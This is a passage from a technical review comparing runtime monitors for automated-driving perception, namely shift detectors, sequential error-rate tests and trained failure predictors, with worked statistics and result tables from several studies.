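| Amazon reviews | −1.5 | 29% | 34% | 8% | 13% |
| Credit default | −2.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 24% |
| Census income | −3.1 | 88% | 100% | 2% | 58% |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 | 95% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Faces | −4.5 | 100% | 46% | 73% | 3% |

On the adult income data, the model became 9.4 points more accurate after the shift, yet 12 of the 15 existing detectors raised an alarm on almost every batch. MMD raised alarms this often on five of the seven benign shifts. It also caught most of the harmful shifts, but a detector that nearly always raises an alarm provides little information about harm.

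CALD briefly retrains the model's final layers to contradict the model's original predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a small labelled set of familiar examples. These aims conflict on familiar data, so CALD raises an alarm if the model can satisfy both more easily than usual. The results are better overall, but CALD still raised an alarm on nearly every batch of the diabetes and bank data. The results also somewhat overstate CALD's performance, because the researchers used known shifted data to choose a training setting for each dataset.

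Nguyen and colleagues give a reason such false alarms are hard to avoid. If the correct answer for each input stays the same, a shift changes accuracy only by moving data into or out of the model scope, the region where the model is right. A detector that measures change across the whole input space also responds when data move within that scope without affecting accuracy.

### Testing whether the error rate has risen

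*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) avoids this problem by testing the model's errors instead of its inputs. The method needs labels for at least some of the new data, but the labels can arrive late. For driving perception, a developer could send a sample of recorded frames to annotators.

The developer first chooses a loss $\ell$ with a limited range, such as 1 for a frame with a perception failure and 0 for any other. The average expected loss is called the *risk*, which in this case is simply the failure rate. Let $R_S$ be the risk under the original conditions. After $t$ new frames, the running risk is

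$$R^{(t)} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X_i), Y_i)\right]$$

where $f(X_i)$ is the model's output on frame $i$ and $Y_i$ is the correct answer. The null hypothesis is that the running risk never exceeds the original risk by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$:

$$H_0:\; R^{(t)} \le R_S + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}} \quad \text{for all } t \ge 1$$

Neither risk is known exactly. The test therefore uses the original labelled data to calculate an upper bound $U_S$ on $R_S$, and the new labels to calculate a lower bound $L^{(t)}$ on the running risk. It raises an alarm as soon as

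$$L^{(t)} > U_S + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

Suppose perception fails on 20% of the original test frames, the upper bound on that failure rate is 22.5%, and the developer tolerates an increase of 5 percentage points. The test then raises an alarm when the lower bound on the new failure rate exceeds 27.5%.

The lower bound has to remain valid however often the developer checks it. An ordinary statistical bound may have a 10% chance of being wrong at one check, but the chance that it is wrong at least once grows with repeated checks. When Podkopaev and Ramdas recalculated such a bound as data arrived, its false-alarm rate soon exceeded 10%. Their own bounds hold at all times simultaneously, so if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the test *ever* raises an alarm is at most $\delta$, which the developer chooses in advance.

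In the experiments, the test ignored shifts that looked serious but did little damage. With a model that outputs a set of possible labels for each small photograph, only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog consistently triggered an alarm. Among the changes to images of handwritten digits, moving the digit within the image was the most harmful, although it looks the least disruptive to a person.

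The test's guarantee assumes independent observations, but consecutive frames of driving video are nearly identical. Rabanser and colleagues call this correlation an open problem for detecting shift in continuous data. A developer could reduce the correlation by sampling frames far apart or from different drives.

The running risk averages over everything since the test began, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. If the failure rate is 20% for 10,000 frames and then doubles to 40%, the running risk takes another 6,000 frames to reach 27.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. But this weakens the guarantee to an average of at least $1/\delta$ steps before a false alarm. With $\delta$ at 5%, that is only 20 steps, so the developer has to choose a much smaller $\delta$.

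### Replacing the labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapted the test to work without new labels. They trained a second model to estimate the first model's error on each input. Averaging these estimates proved unreliable, so they used the estimates only to separate high-error inputs from the rest.

The developer uses labelled data to choose two thresholds. A true error above the first counts as high, and the estimator flags any input it scores above the second. Amoukou and colleagues search for the pair that catches the largest share of high errors while keeping wrong flags below a fifth of all flags. The test then tracks the share of new inputs that the estimator flags.

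For example, suppose the estimator flags 10% of the original frames, 8% correctly and 2% wrongly. If it later flags 20% of new frames, the test subtracts the 2% of wrong flags to estimate that at least 18% of the new frames have high errors. It raises an alarm if, after allowing for statistical uncertainty, this exceeds the original 8% by more than the tolerance.

The calculation depends on the assumption that wrong flags have not become more common. If fog makes the estimator flag another 10% of frames on which perception is correct, the test gives the same result even though perception has not become worse. The guarantee against false alarms holds only under this assumption, which a developer can't check without labels. No label-free estimate is safe under every possible shift.

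The estimator doesn't have to be very accurate. In tests with artificial shifts on four tabular datasets, the estimators explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in error. The method still detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors instead detected 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of the alarms were false.

Natural shifts were harder to detect. The researchers trained models to predict income from census data in one American state and applied them to other states and later years. Even in this data, which is much simpler than street scenes, the method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, while averaging detected 1%. Only 2% of the method's alarms were false.

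### How quickly an alarm can come

The delay in these monitors comes from having to collect enough evidence, not from computing time. The window monitor takes 3.3 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 28 milliseconds for the object detector it monitors.

A monitor with a ten-frame window can still detect a complete breakdown quickly. If mean average precision is 0.6 and the detector suddenly finds nothing, the value over the window falls by roughly 0.06 with each frame and drops below the threshold of 0.4 at the fourth. At ten frames a second and 50 km/h, the car travels less than six metres in that time. But if the detector misses only one pedestrian, the value may never fall below the threshold.

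Tests of the error rate need much more data. In the earlier example, the alarm threshold was a failure rate of 27.5%. If the observed rate in new conditions is 37.5%, a single check using Hoeffding's inequality, a simple statistical bound, needs about 185 independent labelled frames to establish at the 2.5% level that the true rate is above the threshold. The number is lower with a tighter bound and higher with continuous checking. In the census experiment, the label-free test raised its alarms an average of about 430 observations after the shift began.

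A fleet can collect this evidence faster than one car. If 100 cars each contribute one frame a minute, they provide 185 frames within two minutes, although annotators would need longer to label them. The operator could then keep cars off a route in heavy rain, lower their speed or withdraw a software update. These measures can prevent many later failures, but they come too late for a car that is about to hit a pedestrian its detector has missed, since at 50 km/h it travels almost 1.7 kilometres in two minutes.

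The operator also has to decide which frames to group together. Suppose 2% of a fleet's frames come from one tunnel, where the failure rate rises from 20% to 80%. The fleet's overall rate rises by only 1.2 points, well within a 5-point tolerance. A separate test for the tunnel would detect the change easily, but it would receive only one frame in fifty. If the operator runs such tests for many places and wants to limit the chance of any false alarm, each test must meet a stricter standard of evidence and so needs more frames.

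## Which kind finds more failures on the same data, and at what cost in false alarms?

A fair comparison requires running both kinds of monitor on the same frames and scoring them against the same failures. Only a few studies have done this with driving data. In most of them, monitors trained on labelled failures were better than novelty detectors at ranking failures above correctly handled frames, but often only modestly. In the one study that measured false alarms at 95% recall, where a monitor catches 95% of failures, the best monitor also raised an alarm on three quarters of the frames that perception had handled correctly.

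### Lane maps

Advani and colleagues compared monitors for LaneSegNet, a network that draws a map of the nearby lanes from seven cameras. They matched the predicted lanes near the car to the true ones and measured the average gap between the two lanes in each pair. They counted a frame as a failure if the mean of these gaps exceeded half a metre.

The table gives results for 4,439 test frames. "Bird's-eye-view features" are the network's internal representation of the scene from above, which it builds from the camera images.

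| Information the monitor used | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Camera features, whole image | Novelty score | 0.636 |
| Camera features, road area | Novelty score | 0.679 |
| Bird's-eye-view features | Novelty score | 0.729 |
| Camera features, road area | Trained on failures | 0.753 |
| Bird's-eye-view features | Trained on failures | 0.773 |
| Camera and bird's-eye-view features | Trained on failures | 0.780 |
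| Predicted lanes, raw | Trained on failures | 0.809 |
| Predicted lanes, summarised | Trained on failures | 0.825 |
| Predicted lanes, summarised, plus all internal features above | Trained on failures | 0.811 |

Two sets of features were used with both methods, so comparing the results isolates the effect of the failure labels. Training on the labels raised the AUROC from 0.679 to 0.753 for the road area and from 0.729 to 0.773 for the bird's-eye view. The novelty scores were still useful. The bird's-eye-view novelty detector raised an alarm on 16% of frames, where the lanes were off by 0.66 metres on average, compared with 0.47 metres in the rest. The researchers used failure labels to choose this detector's alarm threshold and the form of its features, which gave it some help.

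The best monitor received only a summary of the predicted lanes, including their confidence, length, curvature and smoothness, and how closely they duplicated one another. Adding features from inside the network lowered the AUROC slightly, but the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −0.035 to +0.008, so the true effect could be zero. Averaging over five training runs gave a change of +0.006, and combining two finished scores gave +0.007, both indistinguishable from zero. Rejecting the 20% of frames that the combined score rated riskiest left a failure rate of 32.8% among the rest, compared with 32.9% without internal features.

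The failure label may favour a monitor of this kind. The label covers only lanes that the network found and that matched a true lane, so it excludes missed and invented lanes, and the test leaves out frames without any match. Every lane the label covers is therefore visible in the network's output, unlike a missed pedestrian.

### Driving plans

The second task was end-to-end planning with a system called VAD on the nuScenes dataset. A frame counted as a failure if the planned path for the next three seconds differed from the human driver's by more than two metres on average, or hit another road user whom the human's path avoided. VAD failed in 1,606 of 5,119 frames, or 31%.

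| Information the monitor used | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Camera features | Novelty score | 0.500 |
| Bird's-eye-view features | Novelty score | 0.526 |
| Vehicle state and driving command | Trained on failures | 0.753 |
| Planned path and driving command | Trained on failures | 0.815 |
| Planner's internal features | Trained on failures | 0.844 |
| Vehicle state, planned path and driving command | Trained on failures | 0.900 |
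| Vehicle state, planned path, driving command and planner's internal features | Trained on failures | 0.890 |

Here the novelty scores were little or no better than guessing. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one for lane maps, however, because the novelty detectors and the trained monitors used features from different parts of the system. Advani and colleagues report no novelty score for the planner's internal features, so some of the gap between 0.526 and 0.844 may come from the choice of features.

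Vehicle state and the planned path each predicted failure less well than the internal features, but together they did better. If the car rejects the riskiest 20% of frames, the failure rate among the rest falls from 31.4% to 20.0% with a monitor that uses the internal features, and to 17.1% with one that uses vehicle state, path and command. These rates imply that the second monitor catches about 57% of the failures and that about 89% of its alarms are correct.

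Part of this success is circular, because the researchers used the planned path both to define the failures and to predict them. They therefore tried two labels that depend on information the monitors lacked. The first marks frames in which the planned path comes within a metre of another road user. The monitor using vehicle state, path and command had an AUROC of 0.703 on this label, and the one using internal features had 0.705. The second marks paths that touch the edge of the road when the human's path does not, and the AUROCs were 0.818 and 0.780 respectively. Adding the internal features to the first monitor gave 0.802 on this second label, so they again brought no measurable gain. Neither monitor predicted near-collisions, the label most closely related to safety, nearly as well as it predicted disagreement with the human driver.

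### Turning corners

A monitor can also get a high AUROC by recognising difficult manoeuvres. Advani and colleagues tested how well monitors predicted which paths would end in a direction more than 10 degrees from the human's. The best monitor reached 0.925, but one given only the driving command (the planner's instruction on where to turn) reached 0.795.

The command works because wrong headings are rare on straight roads and common in turns. If a share $p$ of failures and a share $q$ of successes occur in turns, a monitor that knows only whether the car is turning has an AUROC of

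$$\frac{1 + p - q}{2}$$

For example, if 69% of the failures and 10% of the successes occurred in turns, a monitor that only detected turns would have an AUROC of 0.795. Like the earlier monitor that only distinguished night from day, it couldn't pick out individual failures. On strongly curved paths, where most of the heading errors occurred, all the monitors were close to chance.

The same problem was milder for sideways error, which exceeded one metre on 25% of nearly straight paths and 53% of strongly curved ones. The best AUROC was 0.909 over all frames but about 0.70 on strongly curved paths.

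These tests are also *open-loop*, meaning the planner's output never moves the car. The recording continues with what the human did, and other road users don't react to the plan. A plan that differs from the human's driving isn't necessarily dangerous, since the planner might just brake earlier. At three seconds, 79% of the eligible plans were more than a metre ahead of or behind the human's position, but only 32% were more than a metre to the side. The tests also don't show whether a small error would grow over the following seconds or disappear when the planner next updated its path.

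### Missed objects in lidar

Yatbaz and colleagues provide the closest comparison for missed road users. They tested monitors for CenterPoint, a lidar detector, on 150 nuScenes scenes with two labelled frames per second. Their own monitor, TRIM, summarises the detector's activations in each frame and combines the summaries from four frames spanning 1.5 seconds.

| Monitor | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% recall |
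|---|---|---|
| Low detector confidence | 0.436 | 96% |
| Distance to nearest training frames | 0.617 | 87% |
| Trained predictor, one frame | 0.686 | 82% |
| Trained predictor, four frames (TRIM) | 0.704 | 76% |

The first monitor, which raises an alarm when the detector's highest confidence score is low, does worse than chance, probably because crowded frames have both higher top scores and more misses. If each object had a 30% chance of getting a very high score and a 2% chance of going undetected, a frame with two objects would have a 51% chance of at least one very high score and a 4% chance of a miss. With ten objects, the chances would be 97% and 18%. Reversing the monitor, so that it raises an alarm when the highest score is high, would give an AUROC of 0.564, which is still weak.

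The distance monitor measures how far a frame's activations lie from those of the 50 nearest training frames that the detector handled correctly. It therefore relies on failure labels, whereas a pure novelty monitor would use all training frames. The difference may be small, because only 13.5% of the training frames contained a miss, but the study includes no pure novelty score based on activations for comparison.

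The fairest test of training on failures uses the same three layers of the detector for both methods. In that test, the trained single-frame predictor scores 0.679, compared with 0.617 for distance. This gain of 0.06 is between the gains of 0.04 and 0.07 in the lane-map test. In these studies, training on failures has given a consistent but modest improvement when both methods use the same features.

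Using four frames instead of one added another 0.018. Yatbaz and colleagues trained each version three times, and TRIM's AUROC varied by only about 0.003 across those runs. Choosing different scenes may change it more, since the same monitor scored 0.736 on the validation scenes. The result is also slightly inflated because they identified the best combination of layers by comparing combinations on the test scenes.

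The study lacks the kind of baseline that did best in the lane-map and planning tests. A monitor trained on the number, positions and confidence scores of the detected objects might capture much of what TRIM learns from activations, especially if crowding helps predict failures. The poor result for the highest confidence score doesn't rule this out, because that monitor used only one number and wasn't trained on failures.

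### The cost of catching 95% of failures

At 95% recall, TRIM catches about 872 of the 918 frames with a missed object, but it raises false alarms on about 3,872 of the other 5,101 frames. In total it flags 4,744 frames, or 79%, and only 18% of its alarms are correct. The table compares this with other settings, including 80% recall.

| Recall | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Frames flagged | Alarms that are correct |
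|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.239 | 459 | 1,219 | 28% | 27% |
| 80% | 0.502 | 734 | 2,561 | 55% | 22% |
| 90% | 0.642 | 826 | 3,275 | 68% | 20% |
| 95% | 0.759 | 872 | 3,872 | 79% | 18% |

Alarms on randomly chosen frames would be correct 15% of the time, so at 95% recall an alarm from TRIM is only slightly more informative than a random one. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since about 46 of the 1,275 unflagged frames (3.6%) contain a miss, compared with 15.3% of all frames. But TRIM leaves only about one frame in five unflagged.

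The test recordings last about 50 minutes, so 3,872 false alarms amount to more than one per second. A vehicle would merge alarms from consecutive frames, but it could not brake or hand over control this often. Even at 50% recall, there are about 24 false alarms a minute. The distance monitor raises even more false alarms. At 95% recall, it flags 89% of all frames, and 16% of its alarms are correct.

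### Measuring benefit and cost together

Recall and false-alarm rate use different denominators, which makes it hard to see how a monitor affects the whole system. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed three measures with a common scale. *Safety gain* is how much the monitor improves safety, *residual hazard* is the danger that remains, and *availability cost* is how much the monitor reduces the system's ability to do its job.

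To calculate them, an engineer first defines a safety score $R^S$ and a mission score $R^M$ for what follows each output. Let $f$ be the perception model, $f^*$ a perfect one, and $(f, m)$ the model with its monitor. Averaged over the test inputs, the measures are

$$SG = \overline{R^S_{(f,m)} - R^S_f}, \qquad RH = \overline{R^S_{f^*} - R^S_{(f,m)}}, \qquad AC = \overline{R^M_f - R^M_{(f,m)}}$$

In the simplest version, a frame loses one safety point if it contains an error and the monitor stays silent, and one mission point if perception is right and the monitor raises an alarm. The measures then become shares of all frames. If $h$ is the share of frames with a failure,

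$$SG = h \times \text{recall}, \qquad RH = h \times (1 - \text{recall}), \qquad AC = (1-h) \times \text{false-alarm rate}$$

At 95% recall, TRIM has a safety gain of 0.145, a residual hazard of 0.008 and an availability cost of 0.643. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to $h$, which depends on the perception model and not on the monitor, so their sum must be the same for every monitor tested on the same frames.

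The general version can also measure what happens after an alarm. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car driving along a city street as a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun glare and missing pixels in the camera image. The monitor raised an alarm when image contrast fell too low or when detected objects appeared implausibly, and any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

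| What the researchers counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about 76% of the errors, counted by frame, with a false-alarm rate of about 9%. But 15% of the runs would have ended in a collision without the monitor, and it prevented only half of these collisions. It also cut driving time by 80%, because a single false alarm early in a run eliminated all the remaining frames. If false alarms were independent, a 9% rate would give a car less than a 40% chance of getting through ten good frames without one. The simulated car could stop instantly, so the monitor might prevent fewer collisions in a real car.

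### A benchmark that uses driving conditions

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) applies the three measures to monitors for the object detector YOLOv5 on images from BDD100K. Four of the five monitors predict failures from the weather, road type, time of day, and the image's brightness, contrast and sharpness, rather than from activations or detections. The fifth raises alarms at random. The researchers' own design, the fuzzy monitor, learns readable rules for groups of similar conditions, and they also use those rules in a safety case.

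The table covers two definitions of failure. The first counts any missed object, and the second counts only misses in the area ahead of the car that could lead to a collision with a stopped vehicle.

| Monitor | Any miss: safety gain | Any miss: residual hazard | Any miss: availability cost | Hazardous miss: safety gain | Hazardous miss: residual hazard | Hazardous miss: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
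| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 | 0.0000 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

These figures are inconsistent. Safety gain and residual hazard for any miss should add up to the same total in every row, but the total varies from 0.40 to 0.47. The trained monitors' figures are consistent with 1,088 images with a miss, 13 of them hazardous. The researchers appear to have divided these counts by 2,626 images for the decision tree and the fuzzy monitor, and by about 2,290 for the other two trained monitors. The random monitor's totals match neither calculation.

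Recall is safer to compare because it doesn't depend on that denominator. When any miss counted as a failure, recall was 47% for the decision tree, 39% for naive Bayes, 7% for the neural network and 4% for the fuzzy monitor. The decision tree also raised an alarm on about 35% of the good images, so it was only somewhat better than chance. In the measurements discussed earlier, weather and darkness had only a limited effect on miss rates, so a monitor with few other inputs has little information for predicting misses.

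The counts imply that the neural network caught 11 of the 13 hazardous misses, naive Bayes five, the decision tree three and the fuzzy monitor none. According to the paper's discussion, naive Bayes had the highest safety gain, but in its table the neural network did. The neural network's result is still weak, because random alarms on 77% of images would catch about ten of the 13 on average.

The fuzzy monitor has a low availability cost but no safety gain on hazardous misses, although Salvi and colleagues conclude that it can improve safety without reducing availability. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have the same safety gain and an availability cost of zero. The researchers tested only conditions in which they expected the detector to be reliable, and they argue that this left little room for improvement. The benchmark has 13 hazardous misses, which is too few to show much about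 any of the monitors.

### Why the results differ so much

A trained predictor did far better than TRIM in a test on photographs. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested a monitor for a YOLOv8 detector on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and counted a photograph as a failure if YOLOv8 missed anyone. The monitor compares YOLOv8's activations with features from DINO, a vision foundation model. It had an AUROC of 0.929, while three novelty detectors scored between 0.525 and 0.543. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all photographs and at most 65.5% in those that a novelty detector accepted.

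The table sets this result beside the earlier ones. The figures are AUROCs.

| Study | Task | What counts as a failure | Best novelty or distance score | Best trained monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advani and colleagues | Lane maps | Matched lanes off by more than 0.5 m | 0.729 | 0.825 |
| Advani and colleagues | Driving plans | Path far from the human's, or a new collision | 0.526 | 0.900 |
| Yatbaz and colleagues | Road users in lidar | Any miss in the corridor ahead | 0.617 | 0.704 |
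| Zimmermann and colleagues | People in photographs | Any missed person | 0.543 | 0.929 |

Trained monitors lead in every row, by 0.09 to 0.39. The two studies of missed objects differ in sensor, dataset, detector and monitor, so no single cause explains the gap between 0.704 and 0.929. The label is probably one contributor. COCO contains both portraits and crowds, with an average of four people per test photograph, so a monitor could do well just by recognising crowds. Zimmermann and colleagues didn't test the number of detected people as a simple baseline. The corridor in the lidar study reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

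The choice of features also matters. Another monitor trained on the same failure labels, but with only DINO features, raised the share of people found to just 69.1%. Like the distance monitor in the lidar study, the novelty detectors in this study did not measure novelty alone, because they learned only from photographs the detector had handled correctly.

The same method can also perform much better on one dataset than another. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) tested monitors that check whether a classifier's activations are typical of its correct answers. With thresholds set to reject about 10% of correctly classified images, the monitors caught 5% to 24% of the errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 22% to 50% on German traffic signs.

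### When the test data include a shift

All four rows of the table come from data that resemble the training data, so they contain little for a novelty detector to find. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested their monitors on unfamiliar images, including drawings, paintings, tattoos and bad weather. The average AUROC of the trained monitor fell to 0.803, while that of the best novelty detector rose to 0.689. On sketches, the detector being monitored found 34.1% of the people in the images that one novelty detector accepted, and 29.5% of the people in those that the trained monitor accepted.

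Distribution shift gives novelty detectors an advantage only if it also causes errors. In *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) trained a network to forecast the movement of road users from dry-weather recordings in Moscow. About 27% of their test sequences came from other cities or were recorded in rain or snow. The forecasts were off by 1.23 metres on average in these sequences, only a fifth more than the 1.03 metres in familiar ones.

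The researchers compared a density-based novelty score with a small network trained to predict the forecast error. They measured how well each ranked the forecasts by error by discarding forecasts from most to least suspect and averaging the remaining error over every possible cut-off. Lower values are better.

| Score | AUROC for detecting shift | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.500 | 0.536 |
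| Novelty score | 0.568 | 0.440 |
| Forecaster's own uncertainty | 0.503 | 0.244 |
| Trained error predictor | 0.523 | 0.232 |
| Perfect ranking of errors | – | 0.190 |

The novelty score was the best at finding shifted sequences, though still poor. The trained predictor was much better at finding errors, but it barely improved on the forecaster's own uncertainty estimate. As with lane maps, the model's output contained most of the useful information. This result may not apply to missed objects, which, unlike forecasts, leave no output to examine.

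Dario and colleagues tested both approaches on runway detection from aircraft, using images with and without artificial damage. Their novelty detector checks four simple image properties, such as brightness and the amount of edge detail. Their other monitor checks whether values from the runway detector's last layer lie within the ranges produced by its correct detections. The paper reports safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost, which convert to the following rates.

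| Images | Share with an error | Novelty detector: recall | Novelty detector: false-alarm rate | Last-layer monitor: recall | Last-layer monitor: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Slightly brightened | 28% | 85% | 80% | 23% | 12% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Light noise | 32% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 17% |
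| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

On unaltered images, the two monitors catch the same share of errors, but the novelty detector raises more than twice as many false alarms. The novelty detector's recall and false-alarm rate are close in every row, so it hardly distinguishes good outputs from bad ones under the same conditions. Dario and colleagues consider its high safety gain on damaged images a strength, and accept the false alarms because such images are rare. This trade-off is reasonable for heavy noise, where the runway detector fails on 82% of images. But in heavy fog, the novelty detector rejects almost every image, although the runway detector handles 71% of them correctly.

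The last-layer monitor does better than chance in fog, but under heavy noise it flags 46% of the good images and only 6% of the bad ones. This is probably because it examines the values behind each detected runway, so it has nothing to examine when noise makes the detector miss the runway.

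## Does a failure predictor still work when conditions change?

A failure predictor is a trained model, so the conditions that cause errors in a perception network may also cause errors in its monitor. This is the main argument for novelty detectors. Suppose a developer trains an object detector and its failure predictor on recordings from dry days, and the car then drives into snow. If the object detector misses a pedestrian, its activations may be very different from those that accompanied misses on dry roads, so the failure predictor may not raise an alarm.

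A predictor also learns only from failures that somebody labelled. The lidar monitor TRIM learned from 3,040 frames in which Yatbaz and colleagues found a missed road user. These frames came from 560 scenes of 20 seconds each. Neighbouring frames often show the same object, so there were probably far fewer separate failures.

A novelty detector needs no examples of failure, and if it has its own encoder, updates to the perception network don't affect it. But these advantages matter only if it detects the change in conditions, and even then, shift is often a poor sign of failure.

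### What no monitor can learn without labels

In an invented example, a camera at night turns signposts and pedestrians into the same blurred upright shape, and the object detector ignores these shapes. Pedestrians make up 2% of the shapes in city A and 30% in city B. The images from the two cities are identical, so a monitor that has only the images raises the same alarms in both and gives the same estimate of how often the detector is wrong to ignore a shape. The best compromise, 16%, is off by 14 percentage points in each city.

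To state the limit generally, let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that perception is wrong on input $x$, and let $P$ be the distribution of inputs in operation. The error rate is

$$e = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[\eta(x)]$$

A developer can use unlabelled recordings to estimate $P$, but the recordings contain no information about $\eta$, so without a further assumption they are compatible with every error rate from 0 to 1. If two worlds produce identical inputs but have error rates $e_A$ and $e_B$, any estimate of the error rate is off by at least $|e_A - e_B|/2$ in one of them, however much data the monitor collects. This limit also applies to novelty detectors, but they only signal that $P$ has changed.

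One way around the limit is to assume that $\eta$ stays the same, so that perception fails equally often on a given image wherever the car meets it. The developer can then reweight the errors measured on labelled data:

$$e_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\,\eta(x)\right]$$

For example, if perception fails on 2% of day frames and 6% of night frames, a fleet that drives equally by day and by night should expect failures on 4% of frames. This calculation also requires *overlap*, meaning that the labelled data contain every kind of input the fleet will meet. If an input never occurred in the labelled data, $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ is zero and there is no measured error to reweight.

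The first assumption is fairly plausible on roads when the image is clear, because a sharp picture of a pedestrian shows a pedestrian in any city. It is weaker for blurred shapes like those in the example, and for anything that depends on local convention, such as the meaning of a lane marking. Overlap is much less plausible. A fleet that has never recorded snow has no labelled failures in snow, where the developer would most like an estimate. However, a developer can check for overlap without any failure labels, for example by using a novelty detector, which can indicate which inputs fall outside the data that supports the failure predictor.

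More information can also remove the problem. A lidar scan, or a camera image taken two seconds later from closer by, might distinguish the post from the pedestrian, in which case the data from the two cities would no longer be identical.

A failure predictor assumes that the patterns that accompanied errors in its training data still accompany errors now. Researchers can test this by training a monitor in one place and using it in another. Other methods rely on different assumptions. For example, the label-free test by Amoukou and colleagues assumes that wrong flags do not become more common.

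### From one driving dataset to another

*Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) used two datasets, KITTI, recorded in and around one German city, and BDD100K, recorded across the United States. It tested monitors trained on one dataset on the other, with FCOS, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 as the object detectors. A frame counted as a failure if the detector's mean average precision on it was below 0.5.

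The table compares the AUROCs of two of their monitors, both of which use the last layer of the detector's backbone. The *summary monitor* reduces each feature map to its mean, maximum and standard deviation, as in the per-frame monitor by Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub. The *map monitor* keeps the whole maps, sets all but the largest activations to zero and passes the result to a small image network.

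| Trained on | Moved to | Detector | Summary monitor, same dataset | Summary monitor, after the move | Map monitor, same dataset | Map monitor, after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | KITTI | FCOS | 0.837 | 0.614 | 0.810 | 0.474 |
| BDD100K | KITTI | Faster R-CNN | 0.825 | 0.585 | 0.768 | 0.640 |
| BDD100K | KITTI | YOLOv8 | 0.769 | 0.673 | 0.818 | 0.535 |
| KITTI | BDD100K | FCOS | 0.832 | 0.575 | 0.841 | 0.500 |
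| KITTI | BDD100K | Faster R-CNN | 0.840 | 0.657 | 0.830 | 0.433 |
| KITTI | BDD100K | YOLOv8 | 0.901 | 0.525 | 0.920 | 0.516 |

The study contains 22 such comparisons, including those for two further designs. The average AUROC fell from 0.81 on the familiar dataset to 0.51 on the other, which is about chance. Several monitors did clearly worse than chance, and the lowest AUROC was 0.332. Reversing that monitor's scores would have given 0.668, but a developer would need labels from the new streets to know that the scores should be reversed.

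Alarm thresholds transferred badly too. The summary monitor caught between 57% and 80% of failures on familiar data, and between 14% and 98% after the shift. A version of the map monitor that kept every activation missed more than 99% of failures with FCOS and Faster R-CNN when moved from BDD100K to KITTI, but none with YOLOv8. When moved from KITTI to BDD100K, it missed none with FCOS, but its AUROC was only 0.378, so it was probably raising an alarm on almost every frame. A threshold can be unreliable even without a shift. When Yatbaz and colleagues trained TRIM three times on the same data, its AUROC hardly changed, but its recall at a fixed threshold had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

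The summary monitor transferred best, with an average AUROC of 0.605 after the move, against 0.517 for the map monitor. The summary monitor has less detail to learn from, which may have kept it from relying on peculiarities of one dataset. Even so, a distance score in the lidar study did about as well without any training on failures.

Unfamiliar streets may not explain all of the loss, because the two datasets differ in country, camera and annotation rules. For instance, KITTI labels cyclists as a separate class and BDD100K does not, so "person" means something slightly different in each. Changing the definition of failure can also have a large effect, even when the dataset stays the same. On KITTI with YOLOv8, Yatbaz and colleagues raised the precision below which a frame counts as a failure from 0.4 to 0.7, retraining the map monitor for each threshold, and its AUROC fell from 0.950 to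 0.638.

Studies of the more recent monitors have not answered this question. Keser and Knoll report results for LFA on both KITTI and BDD100K, but they trained a new detector and a new monitor for each dataset. Their results show that the design works on both datasets, but not whether a monitor trained on one works on the other. Yatbaz and colleagues tested TRIM on one dataset with one detector and left other datasets to future work. Neither study isolates the effect of a change in weather or sensor.

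The photograph monitor by Zimmermann and colleagues lost much less performance on unfamiliar images. This may be partly because it also uses features from a foundation model trained on far more varied images than either driving dataset contains.

### A predictor that survived a mild shift

The result from trajectory forecasting is more encouraging. Wiederer and colleagues tested their monitors on *Shifts* (2021), a dataset from Yandex's self-driving fleet made to study the distribution shifts that fleets often encounter when they start driving in new places. They report results for the whole dataset, for familiar sequences (dry weather in Moscow), and for sequences from other cities or from rain and snow.

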